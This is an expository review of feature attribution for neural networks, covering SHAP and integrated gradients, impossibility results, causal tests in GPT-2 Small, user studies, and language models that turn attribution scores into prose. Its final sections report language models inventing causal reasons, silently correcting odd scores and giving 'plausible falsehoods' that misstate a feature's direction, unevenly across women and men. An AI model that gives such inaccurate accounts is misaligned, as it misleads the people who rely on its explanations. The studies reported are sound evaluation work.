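Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the output to 2 in the toy model but only to 0.5 in the second model. Deleting "good" instead raises the output to 0 in the toy model and lowers it to −1.5 in the second. In the toy model, "not" reverses the effect of "good", whereas in the second model it subtracts 1.5 whatever the other word is. A reader cannot tell from the scores which model produced them.

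Infinitely many models have the same two scores, because the function (0.5 − c/2)g + (−1.5 − c/2)n + c·ng has them for any number c. The toy model has c = −3, and the second model has c = 0. With more features, the scores leave even more undetermined. A function of ten features that are each present or absent can have 1,023 different outputs besides the one at the baseline, and an attribution summarises them in ten numbers.

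### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about this kind of ambiguity in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user has a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether increasing a feature a little would raise the output. The user sees the scores for one input but not the model, and answers by applying a rule to the scores. The rule could be "answer yes if the score is positive" or far more elaborate, and it may involve chance.

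Two numbers measure how well the rule works. Sensitivity is the probability that it answers "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when the true answer is no. Each is the lowest such probability across all the models in some class for which that answer is true. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, so a useful rule needs a sum above 1.

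Under the theorem's two assumptions, sensitivity plus specificity is at most 1 for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP.

For example, deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the output of the toy sentiment model but not that of the second model, and a rule receives the same pair of scores for both. If the rule must say whether the deletion would raise the output, and it answers "yes" to that pair with probability q, its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

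This example uses an interaction, but the theorem holds without one. Suppose two models each have a single feature, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the second, it climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 in both models. If these trends continue, increasing the feature slightly beyond 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A model with many features can be a sum of such curves, one for each feature. Linearity lets the method score each curve separately, so the same ambiguity arises for every feature.

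One assumption is that the class of models is rich enough that, even when a model's behaviour near the input is fixed, its behaviour elsewhere can be changed to produce any score. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The other assumption is that the question concerns a region around the input that doesn't contain the whole baseline, which leaves room to change the model's behaviour outside that region.

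The theorem does not apply to ordinary gradients if the change in question is infinitesimal. A gradient's sign shows whether a small enough increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and the model's behaviour far from the input cannot affect it. For "not good", the toy model's gradient for "good" is −1, which correctly implies that less of "good" would raise the output. But how small the change must be depends on the network. The output may reverse direction a short distance from the input, and then the gradient is no guide to a larger change either.

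### Trained networks and direct queries

The worst-case models might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks on practical tasks to which the theorem applies. One is algorithmic recourse, which means finding changes that would lead to a better outcome for someone such as a rejected loan applicant. Another is finding spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on.

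The paper presents the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases a test catches against its rate of false alarms. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing, which produces a diagonal line. The experiments used both zeros and minimum values as baselines for integrated gradients. The paper gives no summary figure for each method, so its curves are better evidence that the failure occurs in trained networks than of its size.

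Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether increasing a feature tends to raise the output, a user can evaluate the model at many points near the input and count how often the output rises. Repeated evaluation takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large language model, especially since another question may need another set of evaluations. For the toy model, a user can determine whether deleting "good" raises the output with two evaluations and no score.

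### Replies to the theorem

The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only the worst case over a rich class of models. A particular trained network's scores may still be useful, but nobody can rely on them without knowing more about the network. For example, knowing that the output never falls as a feature increases would rule out the second curve in the one-feature example. Similarly, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones, but they don't establish how common such classifiers are.

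Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, compare SHAP with generalised additive models, in which the output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. A feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the input, relative to the average, so they consider it a mistake to test the value as though it were a slope. Bordt and von Luxburg similarly point out that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient. This is a fair defence of SHAP as a method, but it concedes that SHAP values don't show users what would happen if, for example, their income rose, because that depends on the slope.

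Enouen and Liu also prove that SHAP passes every test on a class of models if and only if none of the models contains an interaction. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, which have no interactions, because the tester has more information in Enouen and Liu's setting. Bilodeau and colleagues allow only the scores for one input, which is one point on each curve. Enouen and Liu treat SHAP as a function of the input, so the tester has the whole of each curve. The curves completely describe a model without interactions, but when a model has interactions, even the scores for every possible input can fail to separate them from other effects.

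Their result suggests training an additive model on the same data as a practical check. If it is as accurate as the network, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that data. On bicycle rental data, an additive model had a normalised error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. The effect of the hour of the day differs between workdays and weekends, and a model that allowed a few such interactions had an error of 6.23%.

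The gap was much larger for photographs of birds. A standard image classifier identified the species correctly 65.0% of the time, but an additive model that treated each patch of the picture separately was right only 33.2% of the time. Letting the additive model combine three-by-three blocks of patches raised its accuracy to 46.8%. Enouen and Liu take these results as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the classifier. The evidence is indirect, because the accuracy of a different model doesn't measure the error in any SHAP score. They also acknowledge that a better-designed additive model might narrow the gap.

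### Scoring the interactions as well

If single-feature scores hide interactions, a natural remedy is to give interactions scores of their own. Methods that do this are called interaction indices. Bordt and von Luxburg's version, n-Shapley values, assigns a score to every group of up to n features, and the scores of all the groups still add up to the total. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, the toy model's scores for "not good" are

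- "good": 2
- "not": 0
- "not" and "good" together: −3

This recovers the reversal and distinguishes the toy model from the second model, whose scores are 0.5, −1.5 and 0. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the recovery is exact whenever n is at least the size of the largest group of interacting features.

Scoring groups of features requires many more scores. A text of 100 tokens has 100 ordinary Shapley values. Adding pairs brings the total to 5,050, and adding groups of three brings it to 166,750. Small groups may still not capture all the interactions a model uses. Bordt and von Luxburg applied their method to a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that predicted people's income, and found that the forest relied on interactions among large numbers of features.

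An attribution method that stops at pairs has to divide larger interactions among single features and pairs, which again requires a rule. For x₁x₂x₃, when every feature goes from 0 to 1, the whole output of 1 comes from a three-way interaction. Enouen and Liu's tables of coefficients show how two indices divide it when limited to pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single feature, while n-Shapley values give 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature. Both sets of scores add up to 1. The n-Shapley values are negative for single features even though these features never lower the output, so the problem with signs can return even when a method scores every pair.

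### A causal test inside a language model

All of these problems concern what scores can fail to reveal in principle. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how well scores matched the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The features were 32,768 patterns in the model's internal activity, rather than words. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

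The researchers trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP to attribute the probes' outputs to the features and averaged each feature's score over 2,000 sentences. For the causal test, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". They tested 116 features that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

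The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| SHAP scores for | Size of score and size of effect | Signed score and direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The correlations for size are modest but statistically significant, while those for direction are not distinguishable from zero. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features each, no individual correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

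Agreement between attribution methods was a poor substitute for a causal test. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked the neural-network probe's features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none predicted the direction of the effects. Attribution methods also do not always agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

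The poor result for direction counts less against SHAP than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the scores explain the probes but the interventions measure GPT-2, so SHAP could divide a probe's output perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 doesn't use the features as the probe does. Second, the scores are averaged, and for the linear probe a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 test sentences and in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so this difference, including its sign, is probably mostly chance. The probe's weights, which don't depend on a baseline, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

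Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed them for 100 sentences, switched features off one at a time, and compared only the features active in each sentence. The average correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Both correlations were much better than those for the averaged scores on the same features, but still weak.

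In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits whose effect on sentiment was known in advance, and checked whether the scores could pick out the features that an edit had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because most of these features are inactive in most sentences. A feature that becomes inactive when a word is deleted therefore ends up close to its baseline value, where its score must be small.

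## Why a full list of scores does not read as a reason

Few people would accept the toy model's scores for "not good", −1.5 and 0.5, as an answer to "why is this a complaint?", even if the attribution is exact and they know the baseline and the rule for sharing interactions. Presentation is part of the problem. Shortening the list or regrouping the features helps, but each remedy hides or changes something. The deeper problem is that someone who asks for a reason wants a few causes that suit the question, while a full attribution covers every feature.

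### Too many numbers

Most models have far more than two features. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) counted the features in SHAP explanations of models that detect attacks on mobile networks. Each explanation gave positive scores to 20 to 25 features when the model had 92, and to 59 to 90 when it had 478. A logic-based alternative, which searches for a set of features that is enough to determine the prediction, with none that could be removed, still needed 6 to 15 features in the first case and 27 to 41 in the second, which is too many for a readable sentence.

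The usual remedy is to show only the k scores with the largest absolute values and add up the rest as a remainder. The total is still exact, but the remainder can be misleading. Suppose four features score 5, 4, 3 and −3. If k is 2, the list shows 5, 4 and a remainder of 0. The other two features seem to have had no effect, but if the model is linear, resetting either of them to its baseline value would change the output by 3.

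A careful summary therefore also gives the sum of the omitted scores' absolute values, which is 6 here. If there were instead a hundred omitted scores of 0.06 each, the remainder and the absolute total would both be 6. The reader would then know that the omitted features all push the output in the same direction and together outweigh either feature shown.

Neither figure can reveal a feature that matters but scores exactly 0. For some of the classifiers that Huang and Marques-Silva describe, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value, so a top-k list would include the irrelevant feature before the relevant one.

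### Units without meaning

A short list helps only if its entries mean something. A score of 0.002 for one pixel does not give a reason for the prediction, and neither does a score for half a word. *MorphoSHAP* points out that larger units have problems too, because superpixels (clusters of neighbouring pixels) can split one structure or merge several, and square patches follow a grid instead of the contents of the picture.

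Merging features also changes Shapley values. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 only when three features are all present, so each scores 1/3. If a developer merges the first two, as they might merge two fragments of a word, the merged pair and the third feature each score 1/2. The pair's total has fallen from 2/3, and the third feature's score has risen by 1/6, even though the model hasn't changed.

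Developers can avoid this by scoring the small units first and then adding up the scores, which gives the pair 2/3. Both results are complete, but scoring the small units takes more computation. With integrated gradients, both procedures give the same result because all the features move along the line together whether or not they are grouped.

Redundant features cause a similar problem. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider the version of SHAP that averages the output over matching data points. If the expected output rises by 1 only when features A and B are both known, each scores 1/2. If a feature C that always equals B is then added without changing any prediction, their formulas give A a score of 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. B and C together now score 1/3, less than the 1/2 that B scored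 alone. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a postcode that matches it perfectly, the result of a fairness audit depends on whether the auditor treats C as a separate feature.

*MorphoSHAP* tries to solve the problem of meaning by scoring shapes, each labelled with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, such as "circle" or "elongated". Participants in its user study preferred the results to standard attribution maps, but this doesn't show that they understood the classifier. A "large elongated structure" is easier to talk about than a pixel, but a reader still has to look at the picture to see that it is a wing.

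### Relations, contrasts and rules

Even a short list of scores for meaningful features doesn't show how the features relate. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores 1/2. The scores don't show that the model multiplies the features, or that one value is a hundred times the other. An interaction index would add an entry for the pair, but the reader would still have to work out from the numbers how the features interact.

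The list also leaves its point of comparison unstated. Miller's review of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask for explanations with an alternative in mind. They ask "why P rather than Q?", where Q is called the foil. A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. A complete attribution also has a foil, its baseline. Kumar and colleagues point out that when the baseline is an average, the scores explain why the output differs from the average output. Few people ask about that difference, and possibly no input produces the average output. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, for example, can have an average output of 0.3.

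A natural remedy is to use the foil as the baseline. Someone who wonders why "not good" is a complaint when "good" would be praise can start from "good", which gives "not" the whole −3. The result reads almost like a reason, and the list is effectively shorter because whatever the two texts share scores 0. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases, not all the causes of either.

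The drawback is that every question needs its own list, and someone has to find out what the question is. If the input and the foil differ in several features, the Shapley values again average each feature's effect over many orderings. Each of those effects answers a different contrastive question, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging the answers summarises them sensibly.

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher Ruben doubts that explanations are contrastive by nature, and thinks that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. The practical problem remains either way, because people often ask contrastive questions.

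Finally, the scores for one input don't provide a rule for the next. Relative to a text with neither word, "good" scores 2 on its own but 0.5 in "not good". A positive score also doesn't show which change would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores 2. But 2 is the highest output this model can give, so any change to x would lower it.

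Pictures are worse in this respect because a pixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another. *MorphoSHAP*'s labels do mean the same thing in every picture, so one can add up the positive and negative scores for, say, small circles across all the pictures of one class. These totals show which shapes tend to support the class, but they don't provide a rule that predicts the next picture.

### Explanation as selection

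Two philosophical accounts from the 1980s support part of the objection that the full list of scores is the real explanation and that short answers are a concession to impatient readers.

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, as well as the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who disagree about "the" cause of the crash may agree about all of this but differ over which part matters for their inquiry, such as the most blameworthy part or the easiest to remedy. Lewis adds that there is no single right way to divide a history into causes, since even the bald tyre has an inner and an outer half. Feature attribution raises the same kind of problem, because an image can be divided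 into pixels, patches or shapes.

*Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton, 1981) describes an ideal explanatory text, which would set out all the laws, facts and mechanisms behind an event. A short statement explains the event to the extent that it removes uncertainty about this text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter, but it reveals one central feature of the ideal text. Statements can therefore explain an event to different degrees. Railton admits to having no satisfactory account of the "information" involved, so there is no way to measure how much a statement explains.

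On this view, a list of scores and a sentence can both partly explain the same output. For the toy model, the ideal text is the formula 2g − 3ng, and the scores and the sentence "'not' reverses 'good'" each give a different part of it. Lewis thought it very unlikely that anyone could know the whole explanation of an event. Neural networks are unusual because much of the ideal text is available, though nobody could take it in.

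Railton's account also shows why a selection should include causes that made the outcome less likely. In one example, a gardener sprays a healthy milkweed with a herbicide that cuts its chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 99.99% to 5%, and the plant survives. The spraying still belongs in the explanation, which is that the plant had a 5% chance of surviving and was lucky. An attribution would presumably give the spraying a large negative score, and a summary that listed only positive scores would omit it.

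Lewis and Railton describe the information from which an explanation can be selected. Miller's review of how people make that selection finds that they rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They choose among causes in a biased way, find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, and fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that philosophers have been reluctant to build such psychological findings into their theories.

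Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of a boy whose mother asks why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I am hungry" may be true, but she is asking for a justification, and "because he stole a sausage from me first" at least offers one. A list of scores would be the same whether the question came from her or from a doctor studying the boy's appetite.

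Kumar and colleagues use an example from Miller's review to argue that Shapley values conflict with the way people select causes. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, even when they know which mutation was involved. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and the baseline has a different temperature and neither mutation. For a beetle with one mutation, the temperature and the mutation score 1/2 each, so the scores don't reflect the preference. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which matches the preference, so the conflict doesn't arise in every case.

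### Simple enough to mislead

If an explanation is a selection, someone has to choose what it includes. Gilpin and colleagues worry that, because people tend to rate simple explanations more highly, developers who rely on those ratings may end up building systems that persuade people instead of informing them. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations.

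They don't conclude that explanations should always be detailed. They propose that a method should let users trade readability for accuracy, and that evaluators should judge it along the whole curve from the most readable description to the most accurate one. The toy model has a short curve of this kind:

| Description, given that the baseline output is 0 | Outputs it determines for the other three texts |
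|---|---|
| "'Not' reverses 'good'" | None exactly |
| Scores for "not" and "good" | One ("not good") |
| Scores for "not", "good" and the pair | All three |

With two features, the third row needs only one more number than the second, but the difference grows steeply as features are added.

Gilpin and colleagues note that the curve of accuracy against complexity is easy to measure for LIME. This method changes the input in many small ways, records the network's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. The formula's complexity is its number of non-zero weights, and its accuracy is how closely its predictions match the network's. For a top-k list, an evaluator could plot k against the sum of the absolute values of the omitted scores. This plot would show how far the short list departs from the full one, but not how well either describes the network.

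Sarkar argues that the trade-off will get worse as models keep growing. Too much information overwhelms readers, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. Explanations that keep the same form will therefore have to leave out more detail. Pictures can raise this limit a little because they often convey more than text for the same effort.

This argument is based on capacity rather than measurement, and it assumes that a larger model needs a longer explanation, which may not be true of a particular decision. DistilBERT is more complex than the other network that classified "this movie was not bad", yet how it handles that sentence is easier to put into words, because it responds to "not" much as an English speaker would. A short explanation of a larger model necessarily leaves out more of the arithmetic, but some of that arithmetic may not matter to the reader.

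In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest replacing the single explanation with a conversation. A language model would track what the user knows and finds confusing, and choose what to explain next. This fits Miller's finding that explanation is social, and it lets readers ask for more detail where they want it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be exhaustive. They think methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better when the model might deceive people.

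### How people read the scores

Whether these obstacles matter depends on how readers use the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study of explanations under the EU's data-protection law, experts disagreed about SHAP plots. One thought they helped people understand the model, one found them "too difficult for me", two thought they might mislead, and another preferred written text.

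In the controlled study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, judge whether cases such as financial transactions were risky. They collected 3,735 case reviews. Each screen showed the model's score, with or without an explanation based on one of eight versions of Shapley values.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest benefit. Three versions clearly raised confidence, making the odds of reporting a higher level about 1.5 times as high as without an explanation. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated the scores on fewer features, contrary to the common assumption that shorter lists are easier to use. The screens showed short reasons in words alongside the bar chart, so the study did not test the scores alone.

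Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested whether scores help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 335 people online to predict its choice between two labels, such as high or low income, from five features. One group saw only the features. Another also saw how important each feature was, and a third saw signed scores as bars pointing towards one label or the other. Participants practised on ten cases with feedback before each round of tests. A further 165 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part, so the results describe the more capable two-thirds of those who tried.

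People who saw signed scores during the test predicted the model significantly better than those who saw only the features. This is the best evidence here against the pessimism of Kumar and colleagues, but how participants made their predictions limits what it proves. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw signed scores learned to compare the total length of the bars on each side, and a statistical analysis of the main study matched participants to the same strategy. When the scores are complete, adding up the bars nearly gives the model's prediction.

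When Rawshan and colleagues hid the scores, only 32% to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, kept using this strategy by estimating the scores from memory. The others went back to watching a few fixed features, like people who had never seen scores. People who had practised with scores still outperformed those who hadn't, so they had learned something that applied to new cases.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a task in which adding up scores could not help. They showed 200 people wavy lines with a heat map that supposedly marked the part of each line an AI had used to assign it to class A or class B, though there was no real AI. Class A lines had a peak in the relevant part and class B lines had a valley, and the rest of each line had similar peaks and valleys. The heat map showed participants where to look, but they had to learn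 what to look for from 20 practice cases with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 more lines without feedback. Each participant saw heat maps at one of four levels of correctness, measured by how much of the relevant part they covered.

| Heat map's overlap with the relevant part | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
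| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Every group saw a heat map, so the study can't show how much having one helped. But a correct heat map was not enough for many participants, since even with full overlap some predicted very well and others stayed near chance.

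Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were close to chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with full overlap.

Of the 23 people in the full-overlap group who predicted at least 80% of the cases correctly, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to use the heat map without working out the rule, while others may have known the rule but couldn't put it into words.

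## Turning scores into sentences

Verbalised attributions describe attribution scores in words so that readers don't have to interpret the scores themselves. A program computes the scores, chooses which ones to report, and writes a text about them with a template or a language model. Each of these steps loses information, and a language model usually adds reasons that the scores do not contain. A checker can extract the claims from the text and compare them with the scores.

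Most experiments on such texts explain random forests or other models built from decision trees, not neural networks. This makes little difference to the writing, because the writer sees only the scores and feature values.

### From scores to text

Attribution scores have no separate entry for interactions between features, and a verbal explanation loses more information by mentioning only some of the features. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig et al., 2022) puts integrated-gradients scores into words for BERT, a neural language model, as it classifies film reviews and news articles. It measures an explanation's coverage, the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that belongs to the tokens the explanation mentions. If four tokens score 5, 4, 3 and −3 and the explanation mentions the first two, its coverage is 9/15, or 60%. The paper doesn't aim for 100% because an explanation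 that covered every token would overwhelm its readers.

A text can mention the features that account for most of the attribution and still be incomplete. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, generated texts that mentioned features with 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution. The SHAP scores added up almost exactly to the change in output, but readers can't recover that sum from a text that only mentions the features. In many systems, the language model that writes the text can't recover it either, because it receives only the top three or four scores.

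When a program turns scores into text, it usually leaves out their exact sizes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) told their language models to omit the SHAP values and describe only the ranking and direction of each influence. Scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 can then produce the same text as scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01.

Readers may not find numeric scores very useful in verbal explanations. In a study by Feldhus and colleagues, eight of the ten participants filled in a questionnaire about texts produced from templates and by GPT-3.5. On a five-point scale, they rated the usefulness of numeric scores at 2.38 for the GPT-3.5 texts and 2.63 for the templates. They rated summaries of the input at 4.75 and associations and context at 4.50 for the GPT-3.5 texts. The sample was tiny and consisted of people trained in computational linguistics,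 but they most liked the material that GPT-3.5 had added to the scores.

Feldhus and colleagues' templates add very little, because they insert the highest-scoring words and phrases into fixed wording, and so they can't misreport a score. GPT-3.5 received each word with its score in brackets and could word its explanations freely. In one example, it described "group" and "growth" as important to the classification of a business article, although they had some of the lowest scores. Participants still rated GPT-3.5's texts highest, and those texts helped them most in guessing BERT's predictions.

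The most important additions to the scores are causal stories, which developers often request. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, instructed language models to suggest why each feature could have had its effect. Their example is a football team whose many fouls lowered its predicted chance of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". The scores include the effect of the fouls, but the reason comes from the language model's general knowledge.

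A loan refusal in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study shows how natural such additions can look. The 48-month length of the requested loan contributed most to the predicted risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported this correctly and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It also gave an explanation and advice that don't follow from the scores. It said that a low account balance suggests a limited financial cushion, and advised the applicant that a loan of about 18 months would be the most effective change.

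Sarpong and Commey found similar claims in published research, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. They point out that no standard attribution method supports these claims without strong additional assumptions. Anyone who wants to read scores as causes in the world needs a separate causal model.

### Checking the text against the scores

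To check texts automatically, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give each one to a second language model, along with a list of the possible features but not their scores. The second model extracts what the text claims about each feature, and a simple program compares the claims with the original table. Three measures come out of this:

- Rank accuracy is the share of features that the text puts in the right place in the order of importance.
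- Sign accuracy is the share of features for which the text gives the right direction of influence.
- Value accuracy is the share of feature values in the text, such as "48 months", that match the input.

Value accuracy concerns the feature's value, not its score, so none of the three measures checks the size of a score. The counting rules also affect the results. Swapping two features in the ranking counts as two errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore values that the text doesn't mention, whereas He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count them as correct. If a text covers four features but gives only two values and gets one wrong, its value accuracy is 1/2 by the first rule and 3/4 by the second.

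The checks also depend on the second model reading the text correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this with 60 texts that GPT-4o had written from scrambled scores, and the extraction method flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts written by people, and 7 of those 8 contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. These are good results, but scrambling the scores tends to produce several errors per text, which are easier to catch than a single subtle one.

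The toy model shows what these checks miss. For "not good", with neither word in the baseline, "not" scores −1.5 and "good" scores 0.5. Consider two sentences about this output:

| Sentence | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "'Not' contributed −1.5 because the model counts it as a complaint wherever it appears, and 'good' contributed 0.5." | 100% | 100% | 100% |
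| "'Not' lowered the score most, and in the presence of 'not', 'good' lowered it too." | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first sentence gives both scores exactly, but its reason is false, because the toy model outputs 0 for "not" alone. The reason would be true of the second model, 0.5g − 1.5n, which has the same scores, so comparing the sentence with the scores could not reveal the mistake.

The second sentence describes the toy model correctly but still loses half its sign accuracy, because the score for "good" is positive even though the word lowers the output here.

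Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call the invented reasons "assumptions" and treat them as a matter of plausibility, not faithfulness. They tried to grade them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. When they edited 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. It did not rise consistently when language models wrote the assumptions from misleading scores, probably because the models made even odd claims sound natural. A better measure of this kind would still only show whether a reason is believable, and an invented reason, such as "not" being a complaint, can be believable.

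### Errors that sound right

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that language models made few mistakes about the direction of a feature's effect when given accurate scores. They trained random forests on data about football matches, loans and students, and had four language models each explain 60 predictions. Sign accuracy was between 96% and 100% over four repeated runs, similar to the 97% for texts written by members of the research team. Rank accuracy varied more, from 82% to 98%.

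The researchers then reversed the sign of every score and the order of importance before passing the table to the language models. A language model that followed the altered table should have agreed with the original signs only about 4% of the time, but the actual figure was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and the run. The language models had apparently corrected some of the signs that made no sense, such as one indicating that scoring goals reduced a team's chance of an award. A language model that corrects odd scores will also hide real oddities in the model it is supposed to describe.

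Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency without altering any scores. They trained random forests on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected from each dataset 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models explained each decision to the person concerned, using the three features with the largest SHAP scores. The table shows the average accuracy when the prompt also included attributes such as sex and age, which the random forests had not used.

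| Language model | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

86% of the sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models made this error for 51% to 59% of the favourable features they described, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, for instance, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

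Such errors can affect some groups more than others. Women in the employment data were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Changing the age in the prompt barely affected this gap, which suggests that the errors came from the feature values and not from the stated age.

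Selecting only some of the scores can also lead a writer to invent reasons. For a third of the students whom the random forest had flagged as at risk of failing, all three top features pointed towards passing. This can happen because SHAP scores explain the difference from an average prediction, while the decision depended on a threshold, here a failure risk of only 10%. The language models therefore had to use three features that favoured passing to explain why a student was flagged. Two models described some of these features as problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

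### Writers that correct themselves

A program that can detect errors of rank, sign and value can also send the text back for revision. He and Martens built a system in which one language model writes the text, another extracts its claims, and a program reports any mismatch to the first model. They started with 100 texts by DeepSeek-V3 about predictions from five datasets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the system reduced the number of texts with detected errors from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, and sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%.

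The improvement is real but somewhat overstated. He and Martens generated four sets of starting texts and chose the worst one to leave more room for improvement. The system also used the same kind of extraction to find errors and measure its success, so an error the extraction missed would not appear in the results. The researchers examined the texts that failed the check but not those that passed.

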